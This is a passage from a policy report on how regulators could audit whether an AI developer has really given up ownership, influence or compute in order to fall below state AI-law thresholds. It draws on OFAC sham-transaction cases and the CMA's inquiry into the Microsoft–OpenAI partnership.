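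Employees are the most likely to know that a filing is false. According to Morrison Foerster, SB 53 has whistleblower protections and the RAISE Act has none. The state that collects ownership statements therefore does not protect an employee who reports a false one. Exit filings should come with whistleblower protection for all staff, not only safety researchers. At Harrow, an accountant might see the medical company's income coming back, or an engineer might find that Harrow's jobs still go to the front of the queue on Tarn's chips. Staff at Calder and Tarn need the same protection.

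According to Mondaq (2026), the FTC estimated that complying with the longer HSR form would cost three times as much as with the old one, and the court struck the rule down partly because the agency had not shown that the benefits reasonably outweighed the added expense. That ruling on federal law does not bind a New York office, but a developer that sued would make the same complaint. The office would have a better answer than the FTC had, because most companies that file premerger notices have harmless deals, whereas very few developers have trained a model above 10^26 operations, and fewer still will ask to leave the large category. Some of those that ask, however, will be shrinking because they are short of money. To limit the expense, the office could ask everyone for the inventory, the list of agreements and the signatures, and request the underlying documents only when something looks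 odd.

Some lawyers who know about the filing will advise their clients not to write plans down. That is a reason to cover unwritten understandings and to protect staff who report them, though neither measure would catch a plan known only to two or three loyal executives.

Keeping filings confidential requires legislation, or at least a careful rule. A planned share sale can move prices, and a developer that expects its filing to become public will describe its plans as vaguely as it can. The RAISE Act exempts incident reports and assessments of risk from internal use from the state's public-records law, but it does not mention ownership statements, so those would be confidential only if a general exemption applied. But if even the existence of a filing were secret, a competitor or former employee who knew of a side agreement would not know to contradict it. The office could publish the developer's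 name, the date of the exit and the ground for it, and keep the agreements and future stages confidential until the developer has carried them out.

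## Checking whether shares have really been sold

After January 2027, Harrow's share register lists ten funds with 4% each and Calder with 30%. Even if every entry is accurate, the register doesn't show where the funds got their money, whether Calder can take the shares back, or who decides how the funds vote. An auditor can find this out from the terms of the sale and how the parties have behaved since.

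No AI regulator has yet ruled on whether a sale like this was genuine. The most developed official checklist comes from the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the part of the US Treasury that administers economic sanctions. Its advisory *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (31 March 2026) lists seven warning signs that a sanctioned person has given up property only on paper.

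### Why sanctions lead to paper sales

When OFAC puts someone on its sanctions list, Americans must freeze that person's property and stop dealing in it. The freeze extends automatically to any company in which listed persons together own 50% or more. WilmerHale's *50 Percent is Not Enough* notes that OFAC has long described this 50 Percent Rule as a test of ownership, not control. A listed person with 75% of a company therefore has a strong reason to reduce that stake to 49%, much as a large parent company has a reason to give up control of an AI developer.

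The Russian billionaire Viktor Vekselberg, whom the US Treasury sanctioned in April 2018, reduced his stakes in several companies. Kharon's *Divestments of Companies Owned by Sanctioned Russian Billionaire Test Treasury’s ‘50 Percent’* (2019) traced these reductions through corporate records. His stake in the property developer KORTROS fell from 74.9% to 49%, and his stake in a metalworking plant fell from 89.45% to 49.45%. A little-known consulting firm called ComplexProm took shares in both. It did not disclose its owners, but its managers were current and former executives of Vekselberg's Renova Group, and a street photograph of its address showed a building with Renova's logo. KORTROS's president held another 25.1% of KORTROS, so no outsider seems to have owned any of the company. This doesn't prove that Vekselberg still controlled the shares he had sold, but it gives an investigator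 good reason to check whether he did.

Prosecutors alleged that Vladislav Osipov, who ran a family office in Switzerland, restructured the ownership of Vekselberg's yacht, the Tango, to bring Vekselberg below 50% while the yacht remained for the exclusive use of Vekselberg, his family and his friends. Osipov replied that under OFAC's guidance, only ownership counts. The Justice Department answered that the 50 Percent Rule is not a safe harbour, according to King & Spalding's *Recent OFAC and DOJ Activity Signals Potential New Era of Control-Based Sanctions* (2025), which described the case as still in progress.

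In its 2026 advisory, OFAC takes the same view as the prosecutors. It defines a sham transaction as one that conceals a continuing interest in property instead of ending it, and looks at practical and economic reality to tell the difference. The advisory does not have the force of law, and OFAC does not treat any of the seven signs, alone or in combination, as decisive.

### The cases behind the advisory

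Most of the advisory's enforcement cases concern Suleiman Kerimov, a Russian oligarch whom OFAC sanctioned on 6 April 2018. Axios' *U.S. blocks $1B in Delaware trust tied to Russian oligarch* (2022) quotes a Treasury statement that the Heritage Trust was formed in Delaware nine months before the sanctions to hold and manage his American assets. In April 2021 OFAC learned of a pending transfer of shares in an American company, allegedly for a sanctioned person's benefit. Its investigators traced the shares to the trust, and in June 2022 OFAC froze the trust's assets, worth about $1.3 billion.

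GVA Capital, a San Francisco venture capital firm whose investments include AI, managed those shares. According to OFAC's penalty notice (2025), the firm's senior managers visited Kerimov's estate in France twice in 2016 to win his approval for a $20 million investment. After the sanctions, they continued to manage the investment and deal with his nephew, Nariman Gadzhiev. By April 2021 the investment was worth about $436 million. OFAC fined GVA $215,988,868, the legal maximum, including $1,988,868 for answering a subpoena late.

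Several pieces of evidence exposed the arrangement. In December 2018 a Guernsey company assigned the investment to a company in the British Virgin Islands, but the Heritage Trust owned both, so the ultimate owner stayed the same. When GVA tried to sell the investment in 2019, it needed approval from the trust's American fiduciary, the person legally responsible for managing the trust, but it sent the terms to the nephew for comment before formally proposing the sale to the fiduciary. In a 2023 court filing related to the investment, GVA wrote that Kerimov had "installed" the nephew to manage it. Business partners in a dispute often describe their real arrangements in court, so an auditor of an AI developer should search for lawsuits between the seller, the buyer and their advisers.

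IPI Partners, a Chicago private equity firm that buys and runs data centres, took more precautions than GVA and still had to pay. A company belonging to the Heritage Trust had committed $50 million to its fund. After Kerimov's designation, IPI consulted sanctions lawyers, checked the names in its documents against the sanctions list, and obtained written confirmation that Kerimov had no affiliation with the investor. These checks revealed no problem, but a senior member of IPI's investment committee had met Kerimov at his estate and knew that the nephew represented him. IPI did not tell its lawyers this. It settled for $11,485,352 over 51 apparent violations, all routine payments between the fund and its investor. OFAC (2025) could compare what IPI knew with what it had told its lawyers because IPI waived legal privilege.

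Jenner & Block's *The 50% Rule Is Dead; Long Live the 50% Rule* reports that GVA also had a favourable legal opinion, as did a trust's fiduciary who settled in the same year. So if Harrow offers a lawyer's opinion that Calder has given up control, the auditor should ask for the facts and documents the lawyer received.

The case against Vladimir Potanin, another Russian billionaire, relied more on inference. Potanin transferred Sentimare Enterprises, a Cypriot company he ultimately owned, to four foundations in Liechtenstein, each with one of his four minor children as its only beneficiary. The United States sanctioned Potanin in December 2022, and in June 2024 it sanctioned Sentimare and the foundations as being under his control. The State Department based this on his earlier ownership and the children's equal shares, according to CBN's *One individual and two legal entities in Cyprus on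 new US sanctions*. The inference is reasonable because young children don't direct foundations, so an adult must do it for them. An auditor could not infer the same about ten professional investment funds without evidence of actual dealings like that in the GVA case.

### How AI rules differ from sanctions

OFAC's approach treats a sale as a sham if the seller keeps any interest in the property, whereas the revenue test in the state AI laws depends on control. If Calder really gave up the votes on the shares it sold but kept the profits, the sale would fail OFAC's test, but a state regulator would still have to show that Calder had control. An auditor should therefore report separately on who takes the gains and losses and who directs the votes.

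Another difference is that a sanctioned person cannot validly transfer property that is in the United States without OFAC's permission, even to a real buyer at a fair price, while Calder may sell its Harrow shares to almost anyone. Most investors who sell shares in AI developers simply want the money, so a warning sign that would justify freezing an oligarch's assets may justify only asking Calder a further question.

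OFAC also has more power over third parties than a state AI regulator does. It can penalise a fund manager or trustee who helps to conceal an interest. A state AI regulator may have to go through Harrow or to court just to get records from Calder's bank or the funds' lawyers.

### The seven warning signs

Davis Polk criticizes OFAC for not explaining how a company can clear a warning sign. An AI regulator that uses OFAC's list should therefore decide in advance which documents would support an innocent explanation.

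**Price and terms.** OFAC looks for sales on unreasonable terms. It regards a sale between unrelated parties at fair value in a competitive market as evidence of a real transfer. An auditor of Harrow would request the share purchase agreement with every side letter, the other bids and the bank records of the payment. A low price may have an innocent explanation, because minority stakes in unlisted companies usually sell at a discount and a seller that needs cash quickly may accept less. Comparing the price with the rival bids and with Harrow's last funding round would show whether the discount was unusual. If no one else could bid, the auditor should ask for an independent valuation.

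**Relation of buyer to seller.** OFAC is concerned here about family members and close associates who hold property on someone else's behalf. For a fund, the useful documents are its partnership agreement, the list of its investors and its managers' employment histories. Vekselberg's sales to his executives would have been obvious from such records. But the people most likely to buy a private AI company's shares are its staff, existing investors and suppliers, because they know the business. The auditor should therefore check whether a buyer has any duty to follow Calder's wishes, or receives pay or business that Calder could withdraw if the buyer ignored them.

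**Purpose.** A transfer is suspicious if it has no business reason or if the buyer has no relevant experience. The auditor should ask both sides for the papers their boards or investment committees saw before approving the deal. Calder's papers might give the threshold as a reason for selling, which would not make the sale a sham. The buyers' papers are more revealing, because a fund that spends hundreds of millions of dollars will normally have prepared a forecast of its return and an assessment of how it might lose money. If its file contains neither, the fund may not expect to make or lose anything. A generalist fund may know little about AI and still have a good reason to buy, such as spreading its risk, but its file should give that reason.

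**Needless complexity.** Companies use chains of partnerships and trusts for tax reasons, to limit liability and to bring together investors from different countries. The auditor should request a chart of every entity between the shares and the people who ultimately own them, along with the tax or legal advice that explains each entity. If removing an entity would change nobody's tax, liability or rights, its main purpose may be to hide someone. OFAC is more suspicious of entities in places that have weak supervision or little connection to the property. The companies in Guernsey and the British Virgin Islands that held Kerimov's stake one after another fit that description.

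**Continued involvement** was the most important sign in the Kerimov cases, and it is the one formal documents are least likely to reveal. OFAC (2025) found that a relative of the sanctioned oligarch had no formal authority over the trust but kept dealing with its investors and fiduciaries on the oligarch's behalf. One of those fiduciaries, a lawyer and former government official, paid $1,092,000 to settle 122 apparent violations. An auditor of Harrow should therefore request messages and meeting records between Calder and the funds, as well as their agreements. Calder still owns 30% of Harrow, so it has ordinary reasons to talk to Harrow's managers and even to other shareholders, but it has less reason to see a fund's proposed vote before the fund's own committee does.

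**Timing.** OFAC pays attention to transfers just before or after a designation, but the dates can mislead in both directions. Kerimov's trust was nine months old when OFAC sanctioned him, and the State Department's *Notice of Department of State Sanctions Actions Pursuant to the Executive Order* (2025) dates Potanin's four foundations to 2014 and 2018, more than four years before his designation. Many honest owners, meanwhile, sell because a designation has made their shares a problem for the company. Timing is even less informative for thresholds in AI laws, because everyone knows the dates in advance. Calder sold in January, when the New York and Illinois laws took effect, but many companies also carry out decisions for the new financial year that month. The auditor should request the earliest document that mentions the sale, such as a bank's engagement letter. If Calder hired the bank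 before the legislatures passed the laws, the coincidence matters much less.

To detect evasive answers, the auditor should keep a dated list of questions and replies, and put the same questions separately to Calder, Harrow and each fund. In October 2021, GVA produced about 173 documents in response to OFAC's subpoena and certified that the response was complete. Two years later, after OFAC had given notice of a penalty, GVA produced about 1,300 more. Delay may have innocent causes, including poor records, legal privilege and confidentiality clauses. A regulator can test whether confidentiality is the obstacle by offering to keep the documents confidential. Even a prompt and definite answer needs checking, because it may be wrong. The investor in IPI's fund gave a clear written denial that was false.

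### A sale that leaves the seller with the risk

A sale of shares at a fair price can still leave the seller with most of the gains and losses. Suppose a company is worth $10 billion, and an investor with 60% sells 41% for its fair value of $4.1 billion and keeps 19%. The buyer pays $0.4 billion in cash and borrows $3.7 billion from the seller. The loan is repayable only from the shares, so if their value falls, the buyer can hand them over and owe nothing more. The seller also has an option to buy the shares back at any time for $4.1 billion. The figures below leave out interest, dividends and tax, which don't affect the basic result.

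If the company's value rises to $15 billion, the 41% becomes worth $6.15 billion. The seller uses its option to buy the shares back for $4.1 billion, cancelling the $3.7 billion loan and returning the buyer's $0.4 billion in cash. The seller therefore keeps the whole gain of $2.05 billion, and the buyer only gets its money back.

If the value falls to $5 billion instead, the 41% is worth $2.05 billion. The buyer hands the shares back to the seller and loses its $0.4 billion. The seller had lent $3.7 billion, so it loses $1.65 billion, about four-fifths of their combined loss.

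If the buyer pays the full $4.1 billion with its own cash and the seller has no option, the buyer takes the whole gain or loss on the shares, and the seller has $4.1 billion either way.

| Gain or loss on the 41% | Company rises to $15 billion | Company falls to $5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Seller, with loan and option | +$2.05 billion | −$1.65 billion |
| Buyer, with loan and option | $0 | −$0.40 billion |
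| Seller, after cash sale | $0 | $0 |
| Buyer, after cash sale | +$2.05 billion | −$2.05 billion |

An auditor can convert these results into an equivalent shareholding. When the company's value changes by $5 billion, the seller's remaining 19% gains or loses $0.95 billion. With the figures for the 41% included, the seller with the loan and option gains $3 billion in the good case and loses $2.6 billion in the bad one. That seller gains as much as a 60% shareholder would and loses as much as a 52% shareholder would, although it is registered as holding 19%. After the cash sale, the seller's gains and losses match its registered 19%.

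Without the option, the buyer would keep the $2.05 billion gain, but the loan would still leave the seller with most of a large loss. The buyer's cash covers only the first $0.4 billion, which is gone once the company's value has fallen by about 10%. If the buyer had to repay the loan from its other assets too, the seller would lose money only if the buyer couldn't pay. An option to buy the shares back at the market price would be much less troubling, because the seller would have to pay $6.15 billion for them after the rise and would get none of the gain.

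Sellers often lend buyers part of the price, especially when managers buy a company and can't borrow enough elsewhere. The combination in this example is much harder to explain, because the buyer can lose $0.4 billion on the shares but cannot make a profit on them. An independent investor would refuse unless it received something else in return, so the auditor should look for a fee, valuable dividends, a supply contract on generous terms or a promise to cover the loss.

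In the example, a regulator would have a good argument that the seller still controls the company, even though the buyer may have the votes on its 41%. The seller can recover those votes whenever it pays the option price, so a buyer that opposes the seller risks losing the shares. Because the state AI laws do not define control, the regulator should also collect evidence of how the buyer has voted.

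### Testing the buyer's independence

Four questions about the buyer cover most of what an auditor needs to know.

- **Did the buyer use its own money?** The auditor should trace the payment to its source, past the account from which it reached the seller. A bank loan that Calder guarantees leaves Calder with much the same risk as a loan from Calder itself. Money from a fund's ordinary investors is fine, provided that Calder isn't one of them under another name.
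- **Did the buyer have its own advisers?** Engagement letters and invoices show who chose and paid the lawyers and valuers. Separate advisers are cheap to hire, so having them proves little, but a buyer that relied on the seller's lawyers in a deal of this size probably wasn't bargaining very hard.
- **Can the buyer resell?** The auditor should look for options, vetoes and lists of approved purchasers. A ban on resale for a few months is common after a share sale. A right to match an outsider's offer is also common, and it leaves the buyer with a market price. A buyer that can only ever sell back to Calder at the original price owns very little.
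- **Can the buyer vote against the seller?** The documents to check are proxies, voting agreements and the fund's own notes on past votes. A vote against Calder on something important would be good evidence of independence. Ten funds that always vote with Calder may simply agree with it, so the auditor should check whether each fund reached its decision before hearing Calder's.

A failure on money or voting is more serious than a failure on advisers.

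## Checking whether influence over the developer has really fallen

If the ten funds that bought Calder's shares in Harrow paid with their own money and vote as they please, the sale was genuine. Calder may still be able to steer Harrow, though. It keeps 30%, and even an investor with a much smaller stake can have great power over a company that depends on it.

Some of this power comes from access to the board. A director votes on large decisions, and even an observer without a vote hears the company's plans early enough to object in private. If one investor has provided most of a developer's money and the developer will soon need more, its managers may also avoid decisions that would upset that investor, even if it never threatens them. An investor that also supplies compute can deliver chips late or serve other customers first. An investor with an exclusive licence to the developer's models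 can keep them from its competitors. A contract may also require the investor's consent before the developer raises money or works with certain partners.

None of this appears in a share register. Most of these rights also have an innocent purpose (a veto over new shares, for instance, protects an investor from dilution), so finding one in a contract doesn't show that the investor runs the company. The auditor has to judge how much power the rights together give the investor, as merger authorities have long done.

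### Three levels of control

UK merger law recognises three levels of control, according to the Competition and Markets Authority's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025). Material influence is the ability to influence a company's policy, for example by vetoing proposals. De facto control is the ability to determine that policy without a majority of the votes. A controlling interest, or de jure control, is outright voting control. "Policy" means how the company behaves in the market, including its strategic direction and commercial objectives.

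The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a deal that gives an investor material influence, and it can review the relationship again if the investor later gains a higher level of control. No percentage or list of rights separates material influence from de facto control. Each covers a range, so material influence may be weak or strong. If Calder can block a merger that Harrow wants, it has some influence over Harrow's policy. If Harrow's managers write a product plan every year and Calder rewrites it, Calder probably has de facto control.

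The CMA looks at shareholder votes, board seats, and other sources of power such as supply contracts and loans that give the lender more rights than it needs to protect its money. In AI cases it has also considered compute commitments, distribution agreements and the prospect of future collaboration. It asks whether the arrangement makes the developer so dependent on its partner that the partner can influence or control the developer's policy. Two investors with identical contracts could therefore have different levels of influence or control if only one of the developers has other suppliers to turn to.

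The American state AI laws don't use these levels and leave "control" undefined. A court might require something close to de facto control, in which case the revenue of an investor with only material influence would not count towards the developer's total. Or it might choose a lower standard. An auditor should therefore record how much power the investor had at each date and what gave it that power, not just "control" or "no control".

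### The inquiry into Microsoft and OpenAI

The CMA applied this test to Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in a decision of 5 March 2025. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, an undisclosed sum in March 2021, $10 billion in January 2023 and a further undisclosed sum in October 2024, which the CMA put at over $13 billion in total. In its annual report for the year to June 2026, Microsoft gives its total funding commitments as $13.0 billion, of which it had paid $11.9 billion. The two figures may cover different things, but when an investor is said to have "invested" a sum, an auditor should check whether it has paid the money or only promised it.

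Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor but had few formal rights over it. Its vetoes were mostly the usual protections for a financial investor, and OpenAI's nonprofit parent ran the company. The 2019 and 2021 agreements had let Microsoft appoint a director to the nonprofit's board, but it never did, and the 2023 agreements omitted that right. Microsoft's formal rights therefore shrank just as it made its largest investment, and an auditor who tracked only governance rights would have recorded a reduction in its influence.

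On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and gave Microsoft less than an hour's notice of the announcement. Two days later Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman to lead a new research laboratory. A large majority of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow him unless the board reinstated him and resigned, and Microsoft confirmed that it would hire any of them. On the evening of 21 November, OpenAI's management announced that Altman would return and that most of the board would change. These events led the CMA to open its investigation on 8 December into whether Microsoft had moved from material influence to de facto control.

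The partnership kept changing while the CMA investigated. Microsoft gained the right to appoint a non-voting observer to the nonprofit's board in December 2023 and gave it up in July 2024. The board grew from four members to ten, most of them independent. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors including Thrive Capital, SoftBank and Nvidia, and arranged a $4.4 billion credit line with a group of banks, which made it less dependent on Microsoft's money.

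The most important change came on 21 January 2025, six weeks before the decision, when Microsoft stopped being OpenAI's exclusive supplier of compute and accepted a right of first refusal on new capacity instead. OpenAI now had to offer Microsoft the business before going elsewhere. Microsoft also let OpenAI build extra capacity with other companies, mainly for research and training, which made possible the Stargate data-centre project with SoftBank, Oracle and MGX. But Microsoft remained the exclusive supplier for OpenAI's API, the service through which other companies build OpenAI's models into their own products. OpenAI also made a large new commitment to Azure, Microsoft's cloud business.

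The CMA concluded that Microsoft had "a high level of material influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy but did not control it. It gave particular weight to recent changes that reduced OpenAI's reliance on Microsoft for compute. Because Microsoft had not moved from material influence to control, the CMA had no jurisdiction. It said this finding did not clear the partnership of competition concerns.

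The conclusion covered the partnership only "in its current form". The CMA did not decide whether Microsoft had controlled OpenAI earlier, for example at the end of 2023. Companies under investigation can therefore affect the outcome by changing their contracts before the authority decides. This is lawful and may be what the authority hoped for, but a regulator applying an AI law may also need to establish who controlled the developer in the past, because a developer stays liable for duties it ignored while it was large.

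### Checking the companies' statements against their documents

In May 2024 Microsoft acknowledged that it had been able to influence OpenAI's policy materially since 2019, but denied that it had gained control. It risked little by admitting this, because too much time had passed for the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) to review the influence gained in 2019, and only a later move to control could give the CMA jurisdiction. The CMA agreed with the admission, and it was probably true, but an auditor should always check what a company stands to lose by making one.

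OpenAI changed its position during the inquiry. At first it denied that Microsoft had even material influence, and emphasised that it alone decided which models to develop and how to divide its resources between research, safety work and commercial products. In September 2024 it sent the CMA an account of Microsoft's position in relation to five critical inputs, with examples of how Microsoft had used these potential sources of influence. The CMA removed the names of the inputs and most of the details from the published decision because the companies asked it to protect commercial secrets.

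The later account may be no more accurate than the earlier one. By then OpenAI was planning a corporate restructuring, and it told the CMA that Microsoft had an incentive to use the restructuring to gain more influence. A company in that position has a reason to describe its partner as powerful, just as it has a reason to call itself independent when a merger inquiry opens.

The CMA therefore compared both accounts with the companies' internal documents. Formally, Microsoft had few governance rights, but the documents showed that it was in regular contact with OpenAI's senior managers and had in some cases used its position as the largest funder to exert considerable influence over commercial policy. One of these documents was a strategy paper that senior Microsoft managers prepared in August 2023, more than three months before the inquiry began. The CMA also cited it as evidence that Microsoft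 could use its supply of compute to pressure OpenAI.

The documents also cast doubt on a claim that both companies made in March 2024 about the clauses requiring consent for some of OpenAI's commercial activities. The published decision omits the claim, but the CMA contrasts it with "numerous instances" that it found in the internal documents. In early 2023, for example, OpenAI approached Microsoft about collaborating with a software company that competed with one of Microsoft's products. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the software company built its own product using OpenAI's API. When an investor and a developer give the same answer, an auditor should remember that both may benefit from it.

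The CMA concluded that Microsoft had influenced the events of November 2023 but had not driven them. The evidence showed that Microsoft had hardly any direct contact with the nonprofit's board after Altman's dismissal and dealt mainly with Altman and other senior people at OpenAI. Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but OpenAI's staff and executives also put pressure on the board. Microsoft influenced the choice of new directors indirectly, through Altman, but not decisively.

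An auditor of Harrow should ask both Harrow and Calder for strategy papers about their relationship, messages from the weeks around any crisis or renegotiation, and files on deals that Harrow considered and dropped. The files on dropped deals are easy to forget because those deals left no contract or announcement. The auditor should give the most weight to documents written before anyone expected an inquiry.

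### How the partnership has changed since

On 28 October 2025 OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Microsoft then held a stake of about 27%, including convertible rights, worth about $135 billion, according to OpenAI (2025). Without recent funding rounds, the stake would have been 32.5%. Microsoft's stake had fallen to about 25% by June 2026 and to 24% by September, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026).

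Microsoft's annual report attributes the fall in its percentage stake in OpenAI during the year to June 2026 to OpenAI's recapitalisation and other funding. The percentage fell because OpenAI's ownership was divided among more holders, so there is no buyer whose independence an auditor could check, as there would be in a share sale. The auditor should check who received the new shares and whether Microsoft got other rights in the same agreement.

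Microsoft did gain other rights in October 2025. OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products now ran until 2032. The licence also covered models developed after OpenAI reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly the point at which AI can do most work as well as people. In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's compute, and OpenAI became free to develop some products with other companies.

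OpenAI was already turning to Microsoft's competitors. According to Directions on Microsoft (2026), it agreed in the summer of 2025 to run services on Google's cloud, and in February 2026 it announced a much larger deal with Amazon. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI and would be the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for running teams of AI agents. OpenAI planned to buy two gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's own chips. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the arrangement but did not sue. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Microsoft said that the existing agreements had "always contemplated" such partnerships and that it kept its exclusive licence.

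Two months later the licence stopped being exclusive. Under the terms that Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April, OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider, including the API services that Microsoft had kept for itself. This was at least the third revision of the partnership's terms since the start of 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026).

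| Date | What fell | What stayed | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Nothing known | Exclusive compute supply and an exclusive licence | The right to appoint a board observer |
| July 2024 | The observer right | Exclusive compute supply and an exclusive licence | Nothing known |
| January 2025 | Exclusivity over new compute | Exclusivity over the API, and the exclusive licence | A right of first refusal, and a larger Azure commitment from OpenAI |
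| October 2025 | The right of first refusal, and the stake (to about 27%) | Exclusivity over the API, the exclusive licence and a share of OpenAI's revenue | A further $250 billion of Azure purchases, and a licence to 2032 |
| April 2026 | Exclusivity of the licence and over the API | The licence to 2032, a share of revenue to 2030, and Azure's place as the primary cloud | A cap on the revenue share, which no longer depends on technical progress, and an end to Microsoft's own payments to OpenAI |
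| September 2026 | The stake (to 24%) | The April terms | Record of $10 billion in quarterly revenue from OpenAI |

The money Microsoft received from OpenAI grew while its exclusive rights and percentage stake in the company shrank. Microsoft received $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the year to June 2026. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the $10 billion Microsoft received in the next quarter was about 11% of its total revenue, and more than it made from either Xbox or search and advertising. At the end of September, OpenAI owed Microsoft $7.2 billion, up from $6 billion in June.

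These sums don't measure Microsoft's influence, because dependence can run in both directions. OpenAI has a reason to stay on good terms with Microsoft because it owes the company $7.2 billion, but Microsoft also has a reason to keep OpenAI happy because it gets a ninth of its revenue from OpenAI. According to The Next Web's *Microsoft’s AI business is booming*, most of Microsoft's AI revenue comes from OpenAI. The $250 billion commitment is better evidence of lasting influence if OpenAI has to make the purchases even when another cloud is cheaper, and an auditor would need the contract to check that.

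Auditors can also check how an investor accounts for its stake. Microsoft doesn't consolidate OpenAI, so it doesn't add OpenAI's revenue and costs to its own as it would for a subsidiary. It uses the equity method, which accountants normally apply when an investor has significant influence but no control. This fits the CMA's finding, although accounting rules and merger law define control differently. If Calder consolidated Harrow while Harrow told a regulator that Calder had no control, the auditor should ask both companies to explain the difference.

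### Two explanations for the changes

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI needed more compute than Microsoft could supply. Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre* reports that this need strained the relationship and that almost a year of contentious talks preceded the October 2025 agreement. On this reading, OpenAI wanted other suppliers and Microsoft got something in return for agreeing. Microsoft was also reducing its dependence on OpenAI. It had invested in Anthropic and was moving to a mix of its own and other companies' models, according to Axios' *Microsoft tops estimates as Azure passes $100 billion annually* (2026).

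The other explanation is that Microsoft kept as much influence as it could while staying below the legal threshold. It gave up the observer right and its exclusivity over new compute while the CMA was investigating, and the CMA relied partly on the compute change in finding no control. At the later stages, Microsoft gave up conspicuous rights and received less conspicuous ones, such as a longer licence or a larger purchase commitment. Staying below the threshold is lawful even if Microsoft planned it, and the CMA made no finding that either company had evaded merger control.

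The later changes favour the first explanation. The CMA closed its case in March 2025, but the companies loosened the partnership further in October 2025 and again in April 2026. If they had been concerned only with the UK inquiry, they could have stopped in March 2025, though they may still have been worried about authorities elsewhere. The timing in January 2025 is also less striking than it looks, because both companies had described the new compute terms to the CMA in October 2024. But the inquiry had already been running for ten months by then, so they may have negotiated those terms with it in mind.

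Avoiding the state AI laws is an unlikely motive. OpenAI had revenue of about $3.5 billion in 2024, seven times the $500 million threshold, so it would be a large developer even without Microsoft's revenue. The case is useful for the CMA's method, but it is not an example of a developer leaving an AI law's scope.

Public documents show when most of the known rights changed and that Microsoft still has a large stake, a licence and a share of revenue. They don't show who proposed each change or why. They also omit the size of the cap on the revenue share, how much of the $10 billion came from that share rather than from cloud services, and whether the old consent rights survived the later agreements. Company announcements don't fill these gaps. Windows Central noted that the tone of the April 2026 announcement did not match an OpenAI memo that had leaked a week earlier. News reports can also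 use legal terms loosely. Infobae, citing TechCrunch, wrote that Microsoft gave up its control over OpenAI in October 2025, but the CMA had found seven months earlier that Microsoft did not control OpenAI.

*OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reports that OpenAI submitted a confidential S-1 in June 2026. If OpenAI lists its shares, the public version would probably describe its agreements with Microsoft in more detail than is available now. It would be less likely to include the emails and strategy papers that could show why the companies changed the agreements.

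### A test of the developer's behaviour

When the CMA explained why Microsoft did not control OpenAI, it cited times when OpenAI had acted independently and out of line with Microsoft's interests by looking for compute elsewhere, finding new investors and pursuing business with other companies. An auditor can apply similar reasoning to any developer by checking whether it has acted against its former controller's interests on something that mattered, and what it lost by doing so.

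The auditor first has to establish what the former controller wanted. Microsoft cited OpenAI's partnership with Apple as evidence of independence, but the CMA found that Microsoft seemed content with that deal. A developer doesn't show independence by doing something its investor is happy to accept. The best evidence of the investor's wishes is a document it wrote before the developer made its decision, such as a forecast of the business the investor would lose.

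The decision also has to be important. Microsoft told the CMA that OpenAI had chosen on its own to connect ChatGPT to Google Drive as well as to Microsoft's OneDrive, but an investor that controlled OpenAI might not have bothered to stop that. Microsoft's stronger example was ChatGPT Enterprise, which OpenAI launched in August 2023 and aimed directly at Microsoft's existing business customers.

Looking at what happens when the investor objects to the developer's plans helps to distinguish influence from control. If the developer drops its plan whenever the investor objects, or the investor can reverse the decision afterwards, the investor may well have control. If the developer goes ahead but has to make concessions it would not have made to an ordinary supplier or shareholder, the investor has influence but can't determine the outcome. If the developer goes ahead and the investor only enforces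 ordinary contract terms, the investor probably has little power over that kind of decision.

The large Stargate project reduced OpenAI's reliance on Microsoft, but OpenAI needed Microsoft's permission for it and made a new Azure commitment at the same time. This suggests that Microsoft used its influence to obtain favorable terms. OpenAI's $250 billion Azure purchase in October 2025 may also reflect that influence, but not all of it was a concession for independence. OpenAI needed a great deal of compute anyway, so the concession includes only what it would otherwise have bought elsewhere, plus any amount it paid above a competitor's price.

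The Amazon deal is probably the best public evidence that OpenAI can act against Microsoft's wishes. Amazon competes directly with Azure, and the sums were very large. Microsoft hinted at a dispute, then gave up its exclusive rights within two months. But if the agreements had "always contemplated" such a deal, OpenAI may only have used a right it already had. The messages between the two companies that February would show whether Microsoft objected and what OpenAI offered in return.

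Harrow's case could be easier to judge. Suppose Calder sells Harrow $60 million of cloud services a year, and in 2028 Harrow moves $40 million of that business to a cheaper competitor. If Calder charges the $2 million cancellation fee in its contract and does nothing else, Harrow has passed the test on this decision. Suppose instead that Calder refuses its consent to a loan Harrow needs, and signals that it will consent if the business comes back. If Harrow then moves the business back, Calder may have de facto control. If Harrow keeps its new supplier and pays an extra $5 million a year for a loan that doesn't need Calder's consent, Calder has influence but could not decide the matter. An auditor who looked only at the cloud contract would miss this pressure, because Calder applied it through the loan.

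One such decision doesn't show that Harrow is independent in everything. Calder might tolerate a change of supplier and still decide whether Harrow releases its next model. Two companies could also stage a quarrel, so the auditor should check that the investor really lost money or an opportunity it valued.

Harrow and Calder may never have disagreed. Both gain when Harrow's business does well, so they may genuinely agree on most things. Harrow's managers may also propose only what they expect Calder to accept. The files on abandoned deals may help to show which explanation is right, as they did for OpenAI's proposed collaboration in 2023. If those files show no conflict either, the auditor should record the test as inconclusive rather than passed, and rely more on the contracts and on whether Harrow could replace Calder's money and services.

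## Checking whether compute has really been given up

Harrow's lawyers can also cite the transfer of its chips to Tarn in June 2028. Under current state laws, the transfer could affect Harrow's status only in Illinois, because the law there uses the word "trains".

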